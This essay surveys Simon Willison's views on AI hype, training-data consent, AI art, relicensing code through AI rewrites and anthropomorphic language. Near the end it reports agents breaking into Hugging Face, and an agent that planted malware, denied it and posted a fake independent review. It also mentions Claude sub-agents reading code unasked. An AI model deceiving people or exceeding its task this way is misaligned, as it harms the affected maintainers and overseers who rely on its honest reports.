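# Simon Willison on AI ethics, hype and existential risk

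## Who Simon Willison is and where he stands on AI hype

Simon Willison is an independent open-source software developer and one of the most widely read bloggers on large language models. He co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites. In 2010 he co-founded the startup Lanyrd, and he became an engineering director at Eventbrite when it bought the company. In *About me*, Willison describes his current work as building open-source tools for data journalism, centered on Datasette, his program for exploring and publishing data. He also wrote LLM, a tool for running language models from the command line, and sits on the board of the Python Software Foundation. He has blogged about programming since 2002, and his opinions on AI are spread across his blog in posts ranging from long essays to single quotations.

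A few terms recur throughout. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Training data is the text, images or code from which a model learns. A prompt is what a user types to a model, and a system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. An agent, in the definition Willison settled on in September 2025, is an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. For example, it might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Prompt injection is text hidden in material a model reads that makes the model follow a stranger's instructions instead of its user's. Slop, Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025, is unwanted, low-quality AI-generated content.

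### How to read the weblog

By November 2026 Willison had filed 347 posts under the tag "ai-ethics", and they differ in what they reveal about him. Some are essays that argue a case in his own voice, while others are link posts, which point to someone else's work, usually with a quotation and a comment. He had published 7,607 link posts by December 2024, when he explained his habits in *My approach to running a link blog*. He quotes liberally, tries to add something the original lacks, and wants its author to feel good about the post, so some of the warmth in a link post is courtesy.

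Willison also posts quotations with just a name and a date, and no comment. On November 6, 2026, he posted a long passage from the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who said among other things that "agents aren't real". This contradicts Willison's own view, since he had written at the end of 2025 that agents had arrived and were extraordinarily useful. Posting a quotation shows at most that he thought it worth reading. In a link post, only his own sentences count as his view, unless he says he agrees with the rest.

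### Against the boosters

In January 2025 the hosts of the technology podcast *Oxide and Friends* asked Willison to forecast the next one, three and six years. His *predictions* begin with agents, which were attracting enormous excitement. He expected them to fail to happen, "again", and a lot of money to be lost in pursuit of "several different poorly defined dreams that share that name". Because people define agents in many different ways, he chose a definition specific enough to test: an assistant that goes out into the world and acts semi-autonomously on its user's behalf. He called it the travel-agent definition, because people who describe this idea always use flights and hotels as their example. He thought models were too unreliable for the job and, above all, too gullible to trust with a credit card.

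He made two exceptions, for coding and research, because he thought both already worked. He had first seen a coding assistant in 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to write Python, run it and check the output. For research, he had been trying Google's Deep Research. He told it that his local harbor in California was one of the largest brown pelican roosts on the west coast and asked it to find others. It drafted a plan, consulted dozens of websites and found a bird survey that ranked the harbor second, with an average fall count of 1,481 pelicans.

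Willison has graded this forecast twice. On December 31, 2025, in *2025: The year in LLMs*, he called himself half right because the do-anything assistant from the film *Her* had not appeared, but agents that work through a task in several steps had. Five days later, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, he was harsher about the whole set of predictions, writing "With hindsight I did very badly" without going through the items.

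That seems too severe, at least on agents. The two breakout uses he named in December, coding and search, were the two he had exempted in January. He did underestimate the scale. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the command line, in February 2025, and by December credited it with $1 billion in annualized revenue. Willison had spent much of 2024 building his own command-line tool and had not imagined such numbers. His definition of an agent also changed during the year. A coding assistant counts as an agent under the tools-in-a-loop wording but fails the travel-agent test, so whether agents had flopped or triumphed by December depended on the definition.

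Some of his other guesses were also too cautious. He predicted that a film using generative AI tools would win an Oscar within six years, then learned that *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had already won seven, had used such a tool. He said he was off by eight years.

### Against the dismissers

A year later he was arguing with skeptics of LLM code. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) granted that people who called the code garbage had been entirely correct in 2023 and for most of 2024, and that doubting it was still forgivable in 2025. He predicted that its quality would become impossible to deny in 2026. Continuing to argue that LLMs write useless code, he wrote, meant "damaging your own credibility".

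Willison changed his mind after several weeks of using two new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. He did not see a turning point immediately. The title of his post about Opus on its release day included the phrase "why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult". In December he had GPT-5.2 translate an HTML parser, the part of a browser that interprets a web page's code, from Python to JavaScript. The job took four and a half hours, during which he bought a Christmas tree and watched a film. In a post tagged *november-2025-inflection*, he wrote that the result "worked beyond my expectations". By January 4, 2026, he was describing an inflection point, where a small improvement in a model happens to cross a threshold that makes many harder problems solvable. Four days later he said he wrote less than 10% of his code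 by hand.

He attributes the jump to a training method. A lab gives the model a programming problem, runs the code it writes and rewards it when the code passes the tests. Code suits this method because a program can check the answer without a human, and the major labs spent 2025 competing to exploit it.

His evidence is mostly testimony from himself and other experienced programmers. Under the same tag he collects accounts of skeptics who changed their minds, among them Max Woolf, who was skeptical of coding agents and ended up rebuilding a standard machine-learning library with them. The software author Martin Fowler reports the same shift. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) quotes Willison and says he himself last wrote code by hand in late 2025. All of these people can recognize bad code and fix it. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theaters and had distrusted AI for two years,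 was also astonished by Claude Code, but he thought it would help a bad programmer make bad programs faster. The testimony therefore supports the claim that LLMs can write good code under expert direction, but it doesn't show what an average team will produce with them.

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human. In the results that Willison reproduced in his review of 2025, the best models of 2024 stayed under 30 minutes and Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours. A 50% success rate is low for working software, and Willison doubted that task length would keep doubling every seven months, the trend METR reported.

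On January 11, 2026, Willison endorsed an essay by Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database. In a link post named after the essay, *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype*, he wrote that he was "glad someone was brave enough to say this". He conceded that much of the anti-AI feeling among developers is justified, but warned that anyone persuaded that AI is useless to programmers, or will soon blow over, is taking a real risk with their career. Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, is an unlikely advocate for AI because he loves writing software line by line and says he does not want AI to succeed economically. He argues that none of this affects whether the tools work, and that programming will have changed even if AI companies never earn their money back and the stock market crashes. Much of the dispute over hype confuses whether the tools work with whether AI will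 succeed economically, and Willison's position depends on treating these as separate questions.

He did so later that month. The company Cursor had announced a web browser of some 1.6 million lines of code, written by thousands of parallel agents. One developer, infuriated by the hype, tried the same thing with a single agent and in three days had a 20,000-line program that could display web pages. Willison ran it on his own site and found everything in place except one image. He had assumed that a browser would need elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines of code. The result suggested that Cursor's thousands of agents were unnecessary and that AI agents were more capable than he had thought. He raised his forecast for 2029 from a browser built mostly with AI assistance to a production-grade one built by a small team.

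The better objections have since moved away from code quality. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (June 2026), Willison recommended an essay by the engineer Charity Majors, who holds that enthusiasts and skeptics are both right. She argues that teams that rely on AI are making real leaps, but are also shipping code faster than anyone can read it and ending up with systems that nobody understands. Willison thought she had captured the dynamic neatly. A skeptic who shares her concern can accept everything he predicted about code quality and still want to slow down.

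### The energy sum

Energy use is a common reason for rejecting LLMs altogether, and here Willison tried to give people a sense of proportion. Willison's note of November 29, 2025 starts from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. For comparison he took an International Energy Agency analyst's estimate that an hour of Netflix in 2019 used between 120 and 240 watt-hours. At the higher figure, a second of streaming uses 240 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.067 watt-hours, and so

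0.34 Wh ÷ (240 Wh ÷ 3,600 s) ≈ 5.1 seconds of Netflix.

Using the lower figure doubles the answer to 10.2 seconds. Willison added that this is "evidently not the whole story", since the calculation leaves out the energy used to train models and build data centers. He thought that these, together with the fierce competition between providers, give the industry a very significant carbon footprint.

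The 0.34 watt-hour figure also calls for caution because it comes from Altman, who heads the company selling the product, and because it describes an average chat query, which is a poor guide to the energy agents use. In January 2026 Willison linked to an estimate by Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code, that his daily use took as much energy as 4,400 typical queries, or about one run of a dishwasher. If each of those queries uses as much as Altman's average one, the total is about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, or a little over six hours of Netflix at the higher rate. The Netflix comparison is a good answer to the claim that a single chatbot question is an environmental outrage, but it does little to settle whether the industry's growth is worth the power it uses.

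### The charge of bias

In June 2026 Willison defended his record on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, by pointing to his posts on AI ethics and misuse. A commenter replied that those posts criticize what other people do with the models, never the models themselves, and that Willison had needed to go back to August 2025 to find one criticism of something an AI lab had made. Willison answered that his work on prompt injection criticizes both the technology and the vendors, because the vendors keep promising that their models are getting better at resisting attacks. He considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade.

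Willison has the stronger argument on this point. Prompt injection is a weakness in how LLMs handle text, and it exists however well the customer behaves. By late 2026 he had written or linked to 163 posts on the subject. A defender in the thread made a weaker case by citing *The solution might be cancelling my AI subscription*, a post from May 31, 2026, in which Willison questioned the value of projects that an agent can finish in under an hour if he then abandons them. The defender asked whether a paid shill would say that. The critic replied that Willison was doubting his own habits while still praising the tools, which is a fair reading.

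The harder charge is that Willison's usefulness to readers rests partly on trying new models early, and companies decide who gets to do that. He began publishing his interests in June 2025, calling his credibility one of his most valuable assets. He takes no money to write about particular topics, but he receives previews from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, often under a confidentiality agreement or embargo, and often with free credits. OpenAI also paid him for his time at a filmed preview of GPT-5. In posts tagged *disclosures*, he lists a flight, hotel and dinners from Microsoft and a preview computer from NVIDIA. At the end of 2025 he was using a free allowance from Anthropic. In February 2026 he started selling a weekly banner on his blog and promised never to write content in exchange. The first sponsor offered in its advertisement to "secure, govern, and operate AI".

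Willison's disclosures show readers where he might be biased, but not whether he is. His record doesn't fit well with the idea that he praises companies in return for perks. After the trip that Microsoft paid for, he called its new coding tool "competent" and noted that it lacked a feature its rivals had. Months after OpenAI paid him, he titled a section of his yearly review "The year that OpenAI lost their lead". His 2025 forecasting errors also came mostly from expecting too little of AI, whereas someone biased in its favor would be more likely to expect too much.

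A subtler bias would be harder to find. One could compare his launch-day verdicts on models he had previewed with those on models he first tried on release day, and check both against independent tests and his own opinion a few months later. If he regularly overrated the previewed models more than the others, early access would be skewing his judgment. His dated forecasts can also be checked, including the one-year predictions he made in January 2026, which can be judged in January 2027. Repeated errors on the side of optimism would count against him. Omissions would be hardest to detect, because someone would have to list the serious failures at each AI company and see whether he was slower to cover those at companies that invite him in.

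## Training data, consent and AI art

Willison's arguments about hype concern what LLMs can do. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he took up the separate question of whether companies were entitled to build image models from other people's work without asking.

On August 22, 2022, the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Anyone could download it and run it at home, whereas OpenAI kept its rival model, DALL-E, on its own servers. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) told readers to pay attention. He was most impressed that the model could start from a drawing as well as from words. One Reddit user gave it a crude Microsoft Paint sketch of a domed city in a desert and got back a detailed painting with the same composition.

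Towards the end he turns to the ethics, which he finds "extremely difficult". The model was trained on millions of copyrighted images scraped from the web. He says he isn't qualified to judge whether this was legal and is more concerned with whether it was moral. He observes that each image contributes only a tiny amount of information to the finished model. But the people who made the images did not consent, and he can see why the model looks like a direct threat to their livelihoods.

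He compares the choice of whether to use these models to veganism. He knows many vegans who have the same information as he does about the treatment of animals, and he fully respects their decision, but "I myself remain a meat-eater". He also expects many people to decide that models trained on copyrighted images are incompatible with their values, and he respects that. But when he looks at the city in the dome, he can't resist imagining what he could do with the tool. He says that if someone made a "vegan model" from out-of-copyright images alone, he would be delighted to promote it and try it, and might switch to it entirely if the results were good enough.

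In the essay, Willison accepts the two facts behind the artists' complaint, that they did not consent and that the model threatens their income. He says he wants to use Stable Diffusion anyway, but he does not argue that doing so is right.

### Seven bytes per image

His remark about tiny contributions is the nearest he comes to a defense, and his own figures allow a check. He put the finished model at around 4.2 gigabytes and the images selected for their visual appeal at about 600 million, so

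4,200,000,000 bytes ÷ 600,000,000 images = 7 bytes per image.

Seven bytes can store seven letters of plain English text. Dividing the model's size by the 2.3 billion images in the wider training set gives less than two bytes per image, so the model can't contain a copy of every image it was trained on.

The model could still contain copies of some images, because the information may be spread unevenly among them. An uncompressed thumbnail 80 pixels square takes 19,200 bytes. If a model stored 10,000 of these in full, they would fill 192 megabytes, less than 5% of the file, and the average for the other images would fall only from 7 bytes to about 6.7. Training can produce this unevenness because a picture that appears hundreds of times in the data has hundreds of chances to influence the model.

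Models retain far more about popular subjects than the average suggests. In June 2025, Willison wrote under his *training-data* tag that it is "very easy to demonstrate" that the image generator Midjourney will draw copyrighted characters from a short prompt. Disney and Universal had just sued the company, and their complaint included a picture of Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* that Midjourney had produced from the words "Sulley, animated". Text models behave similarly. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard asked Claude in 2026 to describe a popular code library from memory. Claude reproduced most of its design, but left out several components and invented names for parts that have none. Sulley appears in many pictures, so the Disney example is good evidence that a model can learn a famous character, but not that it has kept any particular image by an obscure painter.

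Even if no picture survived intact, the small size of each contribution would not settle what the artists are owed as a group. The novelist Robin Sloan makes a version of this point about text in *Is it okay?* (2025). He argues that chips and software are inert without the training data, which he thinks provides close to 90% of a language model's value, though he would accept a figure of half. Each writer's share may be negligible, but the companies could not do without the writers' combined work.

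### Searching the training set

Willison also helped artists find out whether their work had been taken to train AI. Stability had revealed what its image model was trained on, while Midjourney and OpenAI had not. Willison and the writer Andy Baio built a search engine for part of Stability's data using Willison's program Datasette. In September 2022, Willison told The Changelog, a software podcast, that a separate model had scored the training images for beauty. He and Baio used the 12 million that scored six or higher, about half a percent of the 2.3 billion. Visitors could search for a name and see every picture with that name in its caption, along with the website it came from.

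Artists who found their pictures with the search tool could prove that their work had gone into the model, and Willison said they were getting "justifiably very angry". People who made AI art used the tool to work out which names and keywords would produce the style they wanted. Because more than 99% of the images were missing from the tool, an artist who found nothing could not conclude that the model had not been trained on their work. A match also did not show how much a picture had influenced the results. Willison gave the example of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name users added to prompts to get dramatic dragons and wizards, often without knowing who he was. Willison guessed that adding the name would mostly work even if Stability had left out every Rutkowski painting, because so many other artists describe their pictures as inspired by him.

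### Is it a private choice?

On the day the vegan analogy appeared, a programmer who shared the artists' concerns, and disliked AI coding tools for the same reason, objected that it marginalized people like him. He argued that some group always calls what everyone else does unethical, and that the analogy puts AI critics in that group, so people can respect them without answering their arguments. He admitted that he eats meat and ignores what vegans tell him, so he could feel the analogy having this effect on him.

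The disagreement is about whether using such a model is a private choice or participation in a wrong done to someone else. Veganism is an awkward comparison for Willison because many vegans don't regard their diet as a private matter. They believe that farmers wrong animals and that people who buy meat pay them to do it. Respecting someone's decision to avoid Stable Diffusion doesn't help the artists whose work it was trained on, just as respecting a vegan's diet doesn't help the animals.

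The designer Louie Mantia rejects the argument that training does no wrong because people who publish on the open web have accepted that others will use their work. In *Training AI*, Mantia (2024) was answering the blogger John Gruber, who thought it fair for companies to train on public data unless its owner opts out. Mantia argues that "public" means free to access, not free to use. He also points out that opting out doesn't work when other people repost an artist's work, because artists can block AI companies' crawlers from their own websites but not from a social network where a fan has uploaded the picture. The data search supports him on this, since Willison recalled that about 8% of the images had come from Pinterest, where people collect pictures they find elsewhere.

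Another defense is that human artists learn from copyrighted pictures too. When the podcast's hosts put this to Willison, he agreed that the process was similar and said that "the sole difference is scale". He would need five years to learn a painter's style and then ten hours for each painting, while Stable Diffusion took 15 seconds. At those speeds the model makes 2,400 pictures in the time he would need for one. He thought most artists would be thrilled to inspire another person but would feel very differently about a machine. That seems right, and it weakens the defense considerably, since people tolerate imitation partly because it is slow and takes effort.

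Even if taking the images was wrong, not every user necessarily shares the blame. Buying meat pays farmers to raise more animals, but the scraping behind Stable Diffusion was over before the public got the model, and people who ran it at home paid nobody. Someone who makes a picture for fun, and would never have hired an illustrator, does little further harm. Other uses are harder to defend. Willison had already noticed email newsletters using AI illustrations. He said most of them could never have afforded an artist, but some could, and artists lost those commissions. Midjourney had hundreds of thousands of subscribers paying about $10 a month, and their money rewarded a company that trained on copyrighted images without permission.

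The analogy is also too easy on the companies, since it makes abstaining look like the only alternative. Companies can ask artists for permission and pay them for licenses, an option that has no equivalent with animals. Willison has some sympathy with efforts to make companies do this. In January 2025 he praised a House of Lords speech by the film director Beeban Kidron as "a strong argument" against a British plan to exempt AI training from copyright.

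### Cooling on art, keeping the text models

That same month, in his forecasts for *Oxide and Friends*, Willison wrote that generative art tools don't deserve "nearly the same level of respect" as text-based LLMs, because users have too little control over the output for it to be much more than personal amusement or slop, and because many talented artists have loudly rejected the tools. He had changed his mind about control, which was what excited him in 2022. He thought the training-data debate centered on images and video "for good reason", because no artist wants to compete with a model trained on their own work without permission. He still hoped that within six years gifted artists would use the tools to make work that was impossible without them. A year later he mentioned that he doesn't often put AI-generated images on his blog, but he made an exception for one of a kākāpō, a green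 New Zealand parrot, gazing into a crystal ball.

A month after Willison's forecasts, Sloan reached a similar ranking and gave a principle for it. He rejects both the comparison with human learning and arguments from copyright law, and asks what the models give back. He thinks models that only produce more of the kind of work they were trained on, crowding out the people who made it, are "probably not okay", and he includes image generators among them. He thinks leading language models are probably okay, because they translate, reason and may help to cure diseases. This gives Willison a better reason for treating art and text differently than the quality of the tools does. But it still relies on weighing benefits, and it overrules writers who refused consent. Sloan is also uneasy that the argument is so convenient for the companies.

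Language models have the same problem of consent. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its downloading of more than seven million pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Willison thought the settlement might count as a win for Anthropic, since the maximum penalty was $150,000 per book. He was also struck by how the company had acquired books from 2024 on, buying millions of printed copies, many of them used, and having contractors cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. The judge found this lawful. Willison pointed out that when the book is used "the author gets nothing", which illustrates why he had treated legality and morality as separate questions.

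On December 27, 2025, Willison wrote that in "advocating for LLMs as useful and important technology despite how they're trained" he was beginning to feel a little like John Cena in the television series *Pluribus*. Behind a spoiler warning, he quoted the scene, in which Cena defends cannibalism as something regrettable to which there is little alternative. The comparison is a joke and shouldn't be given much weight, but it is darker than calling himself a meat-eater, because Cena is defending eating people. It also makes the excuse look weak, since Willison could do without LLMs but has decided they are too valuable to him to give up.

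### The search for a vegan model

He has kept the first half of his 2022 promise. Since then he has widened the term "vegan model" to include LLMs trained entirely on licensed or out-of-copyright text, and he tries these models as they appear. In June 2025 he ran Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model that the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners had trained on openly licensed and public-domain text. Comma could only continue a text. When he gave it the opening "Facts about pelicans:", its list included the claim that pelicans are very good friends.

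On March 30, 2026, Willison tested Mr. Chatterbox, a model Trip Venturella had built from 28,035 Victorian books in the British Library's collection. Willison had wanted such a model for a couple of years, but he found this one "pretty terrible". Its replies had a Victorian flavor but rarely answered the question. He blamed a lack of data. By a 2022 rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. Mr. Chatterbox has 340 million parameters, so it needed nearly 7 billion tokens, but the books supplied 2.93 billion. Willison guessed that a useful conversational partner would need at least four times as much text as the books supplied.

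The next day Willison added a correction. Venturella had been unable to get enough conversations out of Victorian plays and novels, so he had used Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini to generate more for training. Willison thought this weakened the claim that the model had learned from nothing written after 1899. In April 2026, a team including Alec Radford, a pioneer of OpenAI's GPT series, released talkie, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mr. Chatterbox lacked. Willison counted the base version as vegan but not the chat version, because the team had used Claude to judge its answers.

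The models whose training data raises the fewest copyright concerns can't hold a conversation, so developers have used models trained on other people's work to teach them. Willison pointed out the problem with this in December 2024, when the French company Pleias supplemented its open data with text written by other models. He wrote that if those models had been trained on unlicensed material, this could be seen as "a form of copyright laundering".

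Willison has also been careless at least once because he hoped for models trained on licensed data. When Microsoft announced new models in June 2026 and described their data as "appropriately licensed", he publicly wondered whether these were the first useful coding models that weren't trained on an unlicensed copy of the web. But Microsoft's technical paper described a crawl of 794 billion web pages after filtering. He added a correction and apologized for not investigating further first.

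The second half of the promise, switching if the results were good enough, remains untested. It was never demanding, because Willison offered to switch only when he would give up little by doing so, whereas vegans give up food they would enjoy. The best unlicensed models also keep improving, so a vegan model has to improve every year to keep the gap from widening.

### Code

Willison has released open-source software for two decades, so the models were almost certainly trained on his code. In 2022 he noted that the dispute over GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, closely resembled the one over Stable Diffusion. Many programmers felt that Copilot went against the intent of their licenses, whether or not it was legal. Willison was using it himself, mainly to write tests.

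The question became personal for Willison in December 2025, when he had GPT-5.2 produce a JavaScript parser by translating JustHTML, a library by Emil Stenström. He published the parser with a list of ethical questions, which he answered only after another programmer challenged him to. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code*, Willison (2026) decided that such a port is ethical "provided full credit is given and the license is carefully considered". He had kept Stenström's license and copyright notice and treated his version as a derivative work, which open source exists to encourage. When he hasn't fully reviewed an AI-written library, he releases it as an early test version, and he is considering calling such releases "alpha slop".

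Willison was blunter about maintainers who stop publishing so that nobody can train on their code. He wrote that their values differ enough from his that he would rather spend his effort on welcoming newcomers. This is in some tension with his 2022 statement that he respected people who wanted nothing to do with such models. A maintainer who withdraws is making the kind of ethical decision he compared to veganism, and is one of the people whose work was taken. Willison can consent to the use of his own work, as can Salvatore Sanfilippo, who feels great about LLMs having learned from his code, but neither can consent for other people.

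Willison worries more that programmers may stop needing open-source libraries. He recently had an LLM write a small component for reading schedules instead of looking for an existing one, as he used to. Tailwind Labs, which gives away a popular tool for styling websites and sells ready-made components, cut 75% of its engineering team in January 2026 and blamed AI. The company thinks LLMs keep people away from the documentation where they would discover its paid products. Willison suspects people now generate good-enough versions of those products for free.

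Two months later, a dispute broke out over a developer's decision not to keep the original license. Chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, has over 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same license. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, had Claude rewrite it from scratch in five days and released the result under the MIT license, which lets companies use the code in closed products. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the program builds the new one. Blanchard, however, had worked on the old code for over a decade.

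Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code is independent, and that he could measure independence directly. A plagiarism detector found that the new version was at most 1.3% similar to the previous release, whereas most earlier pairs of releases were over 80% similar. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Willison (2026) leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found the arguments on both sides "entirely credible". He had read the plans Claude left behind and noticed that Claude had consulted one of the old files. Blanchard later published a fuller log. He had pointed Claude to that file and to two others, which he had written almost entirely himself. Two days after the new detection engine was finished, Claude's sub-agents had also read a 567-line file from the old detector without being asked. Richard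 Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis so far for requiring the new version to keep the old license.

The similarity scores are strong evidence that Claude did not copy the old text, but they don't resolve Pilgrim's complaint about exposure and have no bearing on whether it is fair to remove a condition he attached when he gave his work away. On March 12 Willison linked to a spoof company whose robots free customers from open-source obligations by recreating any project on demand. He admitted that it took him a moment to confirm it was a joke.

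He also asked, without answering, whether a model trained on a program can produce a clean-room version of it. Claude's training data included chardet, along with most popular open-source code. If that disqualifies the rewrite, almost no AI-written replacement for a well-known library could count as clean-room. If it doesn't, someone with an agent could get around the license conditions set by authors like Pilgrim in a few days.

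## How models mislead people and are misled

Willison has also written a good deal about how models affect the people who use them, including by giving false answers. On April 5, 2023, he wrote on Twitter that "we accidentally invented computers that can lie to us" and that nobody could work out how to make them stop. Several people objected that lying requires intent, which a program doesn't have. Two days later, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) conceded the point but kept using the word "lie".

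He agreed that anthropomorphism, describing a model as if it had human beliefs or feelings, is bad, and called the models "fancy matrix arithmetic". But he wanted to correct two misconceptions, that ChatGPT's factual answers can be believed and that it is sentient, and he thought the first was more urgent. He thought false answers did the most direct harm because the public had learned from science fiction to expect a computer that knows everything and cannot lie. His favorite example was that a model would invent the contents of a web page from its address alone, which still fooled people every day. The sentence "ChatGPT will lie to you" conveys the danger in five words. He contrasted it with a parody of the careful version, in which a speaker rejects "lies" for "hallucinates" and then "confabulates", finds each too human, and never gives the warning. He expected that once people understood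 the models' flaws, it would be easier to convince them that the models were not sentient.

Willison took the same approach to the term "AI" in January 2024. He suggested using the word the public already knows and then telling people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI, like in the movies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

### The case for stricter words

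The best objection is that human terms could weaken the warning. Ethicists writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute argue that people are far more likely to trust an AI that seems human, which makes its false answers harder to spot. If the word "lie" makes ChatGPT seem more like a person, it may add to the trust that Willison wants to reduce. But people don't usually trust someone they have just heard called a liar. Willison offered no evidence that his wording works better. Researchers could test this by giving new users a warning with or without the word "lie", showing them an answer with an invented citation, and counting how many check the citation.

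Willison and Carl M. Johnson argued on Mastodon about describing LLMs as "lying". Johnson thought the word was punchier, but that the public needed to hear how strange LLMs are. Willison replied that he wished ChatGPT didn't use "I" or answer questions about its own opinions, though he thought it was too late to change that. He was happy to tell people that it has "a bug where it will convincingly lie to you" while also stressing that it only emulates language mathematically. This is better than just saying that ChatGPT lies, because "bug" presents the problem as a fault in a product that someone made.

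Other critics focus on the maker's responsibility. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, philosophers argue that even "hallucination" is misleading and potentially damaging. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* asks writers to make clear that these systems are "products—not people", and complains about headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". Willison has made this mistake himself. In May 2025, writing about a fault that OpenAI had introduced into ChatGPT, he referred to "how much more responsibility these systems need to take on", though the responsibility was OpenAI's (Willison, 2025).

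However, strict language is hard to keep up. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for LLMs are common and spreading. They describe the habit as automatic and unconscious, even among technical experts. They accept that the terms are often useful, but worry that the assumptions behind them may narrow how researchers develop the technology.

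### The case for human terms

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Sean Goedecke, a programmer who blogs about AI, argues that human terms are useful for describing chatbots because companies train them to act like people. A newly trained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Companies then train it further until it answers consistently, as one helpful character might. Goedecke says that calling GPT-4o "more obsequious" than another model captures a real difference. He thinks it adds nothing to say instead that the model produces more text that a human would read as obsequious, just as nobody needs reminding that a television character's nastiness comes from a script.

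Goedecke made a stronger argument in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some agents worked on tasks that helped only the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke says that anyone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would find this unsurprising, while someone who thinks of them only as programs needs a new theory for each behavior. He draws on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had intentions because that helps to predict it. For example, saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king explains a move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers. He doesn't think this excuses OpenAI, which would also be to blame if overenthusiastic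 interns had broken into Hugging Face.

Goedecke's account explains the break-in after the fact, which is easier than predicting it, and a model that merely imitates human writing might behave in much the same way. He says that people who make this second point already agree with him. Prediction is still a good standard for judging particular words. "Obsequious" meets it well, because it helps users see that they should discount a model's praise. "Lie" is less useful. It rightly makes users suspicious, but a liar usually knows the truth and has a reason to hide it. Users might therefore conclude that ChatGPT is reliable when it has nothing to gain, or that it will admit the truth if they press it, and neither follows when a model has invented a citation. "ChatGPT makes things up" is just as short and avoids this problem. Willison was right about which misconception to tackle first, but "they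 make things up", which he used in the same essay, was a better phrase.

Some newer model behavior is closer to lying than a wrong answer is. In August 2026 Willison linked to a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute about agents that had attacked real targets during a test. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supportive review. A summary of its reasoning shows that it timed the review to look independent. People who have learned to call every wrong answer a lie may not notice how this behavior differs.

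### Who gets to say "I"

Readers often assume that an LLM writes Willison's blog, partly because of his dashes. In February 2026 he traced these to a line of code that has converted his hyphens to dashes since at least 2015. He could not stop ChatGPT from using "I", but on March 1, 2026, Willison (2026) set a rule for his own blog that he writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I". He lets LLMs proofread his posts and update the documentation for his software, but he removes sentences from the documentation such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model has made up the reason.

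The rule fits what Willison wrote in 2023. An invented reason for a design decision is the same kind of error as an invented citation, except that the false claim is about Willison himself, and readers would have no reason to doubt it. The rule doesn't depend on rejecting human terms for models. Goedecke, in *Why I don't allow AI-generated content on my blog*, is stricter than Willison and won't even let a model polish a paragraph. Both men want readers to know that a person vouches for the opinions, which matters whether or not a model has a personality.

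Willison has said little about whether a model could have interests of its own. On September 16, 2026, he posted, without comment, a quotation from Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, against treating models as though they have "feelings, preferences, rights". Suleyman argues that the evidence doesn't justify treating them this way and that doing so would make AI harder to contain. Willison had posted a similar passage from him in August 2025.

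Willison's own words only hint at his view of model welfare. In 2023 he wrote flatly that systems like ChatGPT have no opinions, feelings or sense of self. In May 2025 he read the technical report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and remarked that its fifth chapter "gets really weird". That chapter discusses model welfare and describes how two copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, drifted into joyful spiritual language. He may have meant that either the welfare discussion or the conversations were weird. He seems likely to be skeptical of model welfare, but this is an inference from an old statement and a passing joke, and he hasn't responded to those who take the idea seriously. Anthropic's position has since become firmer. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) quotes the company as thinking it "increasingly likely" that more powerful models have experiences or welfare that matter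 in their own right. Goedecke doubts that LLMs have an inner life, but thinks that nobody knows and that people should err on the side of empathy.

### Gullibility

Models can also take in false information and act on it. Willison's review of the year, *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023* (2023), calls this gullibility and describes it as the biggest unsolved problem. Models "believe" (his quotation marks) what is in their training data, then what companies add in later training, then what is in the prompt. They need to do this to be useful, because a model that disregarded a user's document could not summarize it. But a personal assistant who believed everything they heard would cause problems for their employer.

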